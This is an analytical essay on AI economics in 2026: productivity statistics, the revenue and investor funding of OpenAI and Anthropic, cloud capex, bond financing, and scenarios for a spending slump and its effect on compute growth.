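American productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but probably for reasons other than AI. Output per hour in American business rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune gives an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. The latest year supports their view, since productivity grew no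 faster than its average since 2019 even though companies were using much more AI.

Even if AI had caused the whole difference of 0.7 points a year, the bottleneck formula suggests that the automated share of tasks was rising by only about a third of a percentage point a year. At that pace, automating another tenth of all tasks would take about 30 years.

Current statistics may understate AI's effect on output. A company that spends a year reorganising around AI pays its staff to build new procedures, which national accounts mostly don't count as output. Measured productivity then falls at first and rises later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Electricity and computers both took years to show up in productivity statistics. The present data therefore shouldn't be treated as a forecast, but a delay of years also weakens the output loop, because the extra income arrives too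 late to pay for the next generation of chips.

### A growth figure that would count as evidence

Growth in the third quarter of 2026 wouldn't be enough to show that AI raises output. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts it at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from a first estimate of 3.4%. Software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because of new data on software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). The revision changed only the estimate of what companies had produced. Growth over the last four quarters averaged about 2.2%.

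Productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better measure than GDP of whether using AI raises output, because hiring people to build data centres raises both output and hours. American productivity grew by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, during and after the internet boom, and then slowed. Growth of 3% would therefore be evidence only of another ordinary technology boom. Growth of 4% or more for at least three years, with productivity rising fastest in the industries most exposed to AI, would be strong evidence that using AI below human level was raising output.

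That would still not show that the loop had closed, because higher output also has to pay for noticeably more compute. Once spending reaches Cotra's ceiling, on her assumptions for hardware and algorithms, raising GDP growth from 3% to 5% would make effective compute grow only about 3% faster, and raising it to 10% would make effective compute grow about 12% faster. A forecaster should therefore look for output growth near 10% a year, still rising after AI investment has stopped growing as a share of GDP, before giving the output loop a large role in the arrival of human-level AI.

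## What pays for the hardware: revenue, investors or economic growth?

Most of the money for the AI boom comes from customers and investors, and very little has come from economic growth so far. An AI company can spend its revenue within months of earning it. Investors pay years before the revenue they hope for arrives, but they can stop within weeks. Growth of the whole economy takes the longest to reach chip buyers.

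The loop through one company can therefore be strong without much effect on GDP, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. They also warn that a lack of capital could slow the growth of compute.

The large cloud companies can also pay for hardware with profits from their older businesses. Google's advertising brought in $82 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $31 billion from its cloud business, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. When Google's parent company, Alphabet, spends advertising profits on data centres, it is betting on future AI revenue much as an outside investor would.

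### What customers pay for

Anthropic is legally responsible for its figures because they come from the prospectus for its November share sale, but quarterly figures in a prospectus are normally unaudited. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter, and an operating loss of $567 million. Ehsan's (2026) *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* reports that annualised revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year, had reached $81 billion by November.

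OpenAI's recent figures come mostly from leaks. Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*, citing investor documents seen by The Wall Street Journal, reports that revenue rose by about 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* puts annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify this, but that its own source had also given $50 billion for September.

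Mills (2026) had reported a figure near $70 billion in *Scoop* in September, also from unnamed sources. If that figure was September's sales multiplied by twelve, OpenAI would have earned $5.8 billion of the quarter's $10 billion in that month alone. The lower figure fits the quarterly total much better.

The two companies' revenues are hard to compare because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). If a customer pays $100 and the cloud partner keeps $20, the first method gives revenue of $100 and the second gives $80.

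Even so, revenue covers much less of OpenAI's costs than of Anthropic's. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue covered about 48% of its adjusted operating costs, while Anthropic's covered about 118%, based on the 15% adjusted margin in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

Anthropic still depends on investors for its expansion. It raised $65 billion in May (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*) and $81 billion from the share sale. The total is more than four times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. Customers pay for the compute Anthropic uses now, but investors are paying for much of what it will use later.

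### Is revenue growing faster than spending?

Over the past year, Anthropic's revenue grew faster than its compute and infrastructure costs. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times the figure for the same months of 2025, while those costs were a little over four times as high. But from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, revenue grew by 47% and the costs grew by about 79%, from $5.6 billion to $10 billion, so revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.70.

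Scarcity explains part of this. A company that underestimates demand has to pay extra to catch up. Anthropic, for example, secured $5 billion of compute through short-term deals, which cost significantly more than multiyear contracts.

Combining OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue removes the effect of customers switching between them. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that their combined annualised revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. By November it was about $131 billion. The increase since August is equivalent to growing roughly 2.4 times a year, compared with more than sixfold earlier in 2026.

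Capex at the four largest cloud companies grew by 84% over the latest year, so revenue at the two AI companies is still growing faster in percentage terms. In dollars, however, the AI companies' annualised revenue rose by only about $100 billion in 2026, while the cloud companies' annual capex is rising by more than $300 billion.

The cloud companies can no longer cover all of that from their own cash. The combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon, which is the cash left from their operations after capex, fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the Financial Times. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion. Since the four companies spent $207 billion on capex, their operations must have generated roughly $180 billion, or 87% of that spending.

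LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a similar Bank of America forecast for 2027, with capital spending of up to $1,163 billion and a cash shortfall of about $163 billion.

Bonds fill much of the gap. The same four companies and Oracle sold over $370.7 billion of bonds in 2026 by early November, about a fifth of all investment-grade corporate bonds sold in the United States, according to The Standard's *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high*. Goldman Sachs expects bonds to fund 35% of large cloud companies' capex in 2027, about the same share as in 2026. Measures that include more borrowers are higher. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports both that estimate and a Federal Reserve measure of more than $680 billion, which leaves out some private placements.

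### When a supplier invests in its customer

Amazon designs AI chips and rents out computing capacity, and it also owns part of Anthropic, one of its largest customers. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives the sums on each side of the arrangement, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes the companies' overlapping roles. The money moves as follows:

1. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more.
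2. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud computing, as part of a set of contracts that last seven to ten years.
3. As Anthropic pays for capacity, Amazon records the payments as cloud revenue.
4. Amazon buys chips and builds data centres to supply Anthropic, and also resells Claude to its own customers.
5. If Claude sells well, Amazon's stake in Anthropic becomes more valuable and both companies can raise money more easily.

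Amazon's orders, Anthropic's growth and Anthropic's valuation all depend on whether customers keep paying for Claude, so they are not independent signs of demand for AI.

If a hardware supplier invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on the supplier's servers, the supplier reports $10 billion of sales even though no outside customer has paid anything. A forecaster who counts those sales as AI revenue would wrongly conclude that the revenue loop is strong, because the money came from an investor.

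Amazon's $33 billion investment would cover only 30% of Anthropic's commitment, though, even if Anthropic spent all of it on Amazon's services. Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic and expects $114.5 billion of purchases, so its investment would cover at most 35%. Other investors or Anthropic's customers have to pay the rest.

OpenAI relied much more on investors in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an audited statement, made public through a journalist rather than a regulatory filing, that shows OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier and a major shareholder, so Microsoft received more than OpenAI's entire revenue.

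### How long can spending grow this fast?

Suppose the four cloud companies spend $725 billion in 2026, near the bottom of their guidance, and increase this by 77% a year, slightly less than the latest growth rate. Suppose also that US GDP is about $32 trillion and grows by 5% a year in current dollars. Spending reaches 10% of GDP after n years, where:

725 × 1.77ⁿ = 0.10 × 32,000 × 1.05ⁿ

This gives n = log(3,200 ÷ 725) ÷ log(1.77 ÷ 1.05), or about 2.8 years.

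| Year | Capex of the four companies | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $725 billion | 2.3% |
| 2027 | $1.28 trillion | 3.8% |
| 2028 | $2.27 trillion | 6.4% |
| 2029 | $4.02 trillion | 10.9% |

How long it takes to reach 10% depends heavily on the growth rate. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely for 2027, which would be 38% growth. At that rate, it would take about five and a half years.

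Part of the spending happens abroad, so spending equal to 10% of US GDP would use less than 10% of US output. Compared with world output of roughly $110 trillion, spending could grow 77% a year for about five years before reaching 10% of it.

The companies would probably run short of money first. Bank of America's forecast implies that their operations will generate about $1 trillion of cash in 2027. If that grew by 20% in 2028, they would still need another $1.1 trillion to pay for the capex in the table. That is more than half of all the investment-grade bonds American companies had sold in 2026 by early November, which was already a record. Capex growth of 77% a year looks implausible beyond 2027 unless AI revenue rises much faster than it has since August.

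### If revenue disappoints

The revenue loop runs in reverse when weak sales make capital more expensive and companies buy less compute. AI progress then slows, which makes it harder for sales to recover.

Investors can make this effect stronger than revenue alone would. Suppose an AI company earns $50 billion and investors add another $50 billion because they expect revenue to double. If it does and investors match it again, next year's budget is $200 billion. If revenue reaches only $75 billion and investors then provide only $25 billion, the budget is $100 billion, which is 50% lower even though revenue is only 25% lower than expected.

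Some of these links are visible at OpenAI in late 2026. Its sales rose sharply after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled after the weak reception of GPT-6.2. Its investors have become more worried about its finances, and it has cut the size and target valuation of its latest funding round. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses. Advertising is currently bringing in revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year, so it would have to grow a lot to make up the shortfall.

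Investors have also come to see borrowing as riskier. In October, the annual cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record of about $325,000 for every $10 million. The four cloud companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter results.

Budgets have not fallen with share prices. Alphabet's shares fell by 13%, but the company still expects to increase capex significantly in 2027. Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above their listing price in early December, so investors have not abandoned AI.

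Long contracts would also delay any cuts. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute, with $70 billion due over the next 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. Tully estimates that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of its main infrastructure contracts. Compute would keep arriving for some time after sales weakened, but a company that couldn't meet its obligations might then have to cut spending suddenly.

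OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, that would be almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its current annualised revenue. OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, which would cover about three years of losses at the third-quarter rate but not the larger bills to come.

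### A slump like the one in telecoms

American telecom companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to build fibre-optic networks. Their capital spending peaked in 2000 at about 1% of GDP, then roughly halved within three years. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel had lent customers money to buy their products, and lost much of it when those customers failed. The four cloud companies' planned spending for 2026 is about twice the 2000 telecom peak as a share of GDP.

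A slump as fast as that one would slow the growth of compute without stopping it. Suppose installed compute has been tripling every year and 30% of it wears out annually, as in GATE. Budgets then halve over three years, while compute per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year. Installed compute grows by 61% in the first year, 37% in the second and 28% in the third. After three years it is 2.8 times as large, compared with 27 times if the boom had continued. At the boom's pace, compute would have grown 2.8 times in under a year, so the slump delays it by about two years. Even if MTAIR was right that budgets would recover before human-level AI arrived, that delay could still affect a forecast.

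The effect on AI progress depends on whether algorithms can keep improving without rapid growth in compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on that growth. They cite Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate algorithmic progress at 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. However, Cunningham and colleagues also report that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, although researchers may have discovered some of those improvements while working on much larger systems.

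In the slump above, compute grows about 1.4-fold a year. If algorithms still improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow 4.2-fold a year instead of ninefold, and progress measured on a logarithmic scale would be about a third slower. If algorithmic gains also dropped to 1.5-fold a year, progress would be about two thirds slower.

### Sound investment or bubble?

People who think the spending is sound can cite strong demand. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year, Microsoft's Azure grew by 48%, and Amazon's cloud business grew by 39% to $46 billion a quarter. Anthropic's revenue from customers exceeds its compute costs, and buyers still can't get as many chips as they want. Amazon's chief executive expects cloud revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

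Capex also doesn't have to pay for itself in one year. Alphabet spends about 65% of its infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment that it expects to use for six years, and the rest on data centres that last seven to 40 years. If the same split applied to all $725 billion and the data centres lasted 20 years, the annual cost would be about $91 billion. That seems manageable compared with the recent growth in AI revenue.

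But if the servers stayed useful for only three years, the annual cost would be about $170 billion. Each year of heavy spending adds another such annual cost, before electricity, staff and interest. The case for a bubble depends partly on how quickly new chips make old ones unprofitable. High rents for the H100, a chip from 2022, suggest that old chips can keep earning money, although rents would fall in a glut.

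Some of the demand is also less secure than it appears from the totals. Payments from OpenAI and Anthropic count as cloud revenue, so adding AI companies' sales to cloud companies' sales counts some money twice. Asianet Newsable asks how much Anthropic earns from developers who use Claude's answers to train their own systems, a practice Anthropic is trying to limit. Meta says its Muse models are very expensive to run and will become profitable only after efficiency improves greatly and revenue grows.

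The evidence fits a real and growing market in which spending has run ahead of revenue. Such a market can still be a bubble for investors. Many of the companies that built telecom networks went bankrupt before the networks proved useful. For forecasting AI progress, it matters most whether budgets keep growing while revenue catches up, and OpenAI's stall makes that less certain than it seemed in August.

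### Figures that would separate revenue from expectations

The most useful figure would be the share of compute spending that AI companies cover with cash from outside customers, excluding money from suppliers and other investors. OpenAI's losses suggest that its share is much lower than Anthropic's. Cloud companies could help by publishing how much of their revenue and future orders comes from AI developers they partly own. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, so it matters whether the customers it is buying for can pay.

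Forecasters could also watch hardware budgets when revenue and investors' enthusiasm move in opposite directions. If AI revenue keeps growing while share prices fall and borrowing costs rise, steady budgets would show that revenue can support the spending. If budgets fall anyway, the spending depended more on expectations than forecasters would have inferred from sales. If OpenAI's revenue instead stays near $50 billion through 2027 while its purchases of compute keep rising, investors will be paying for the increase.
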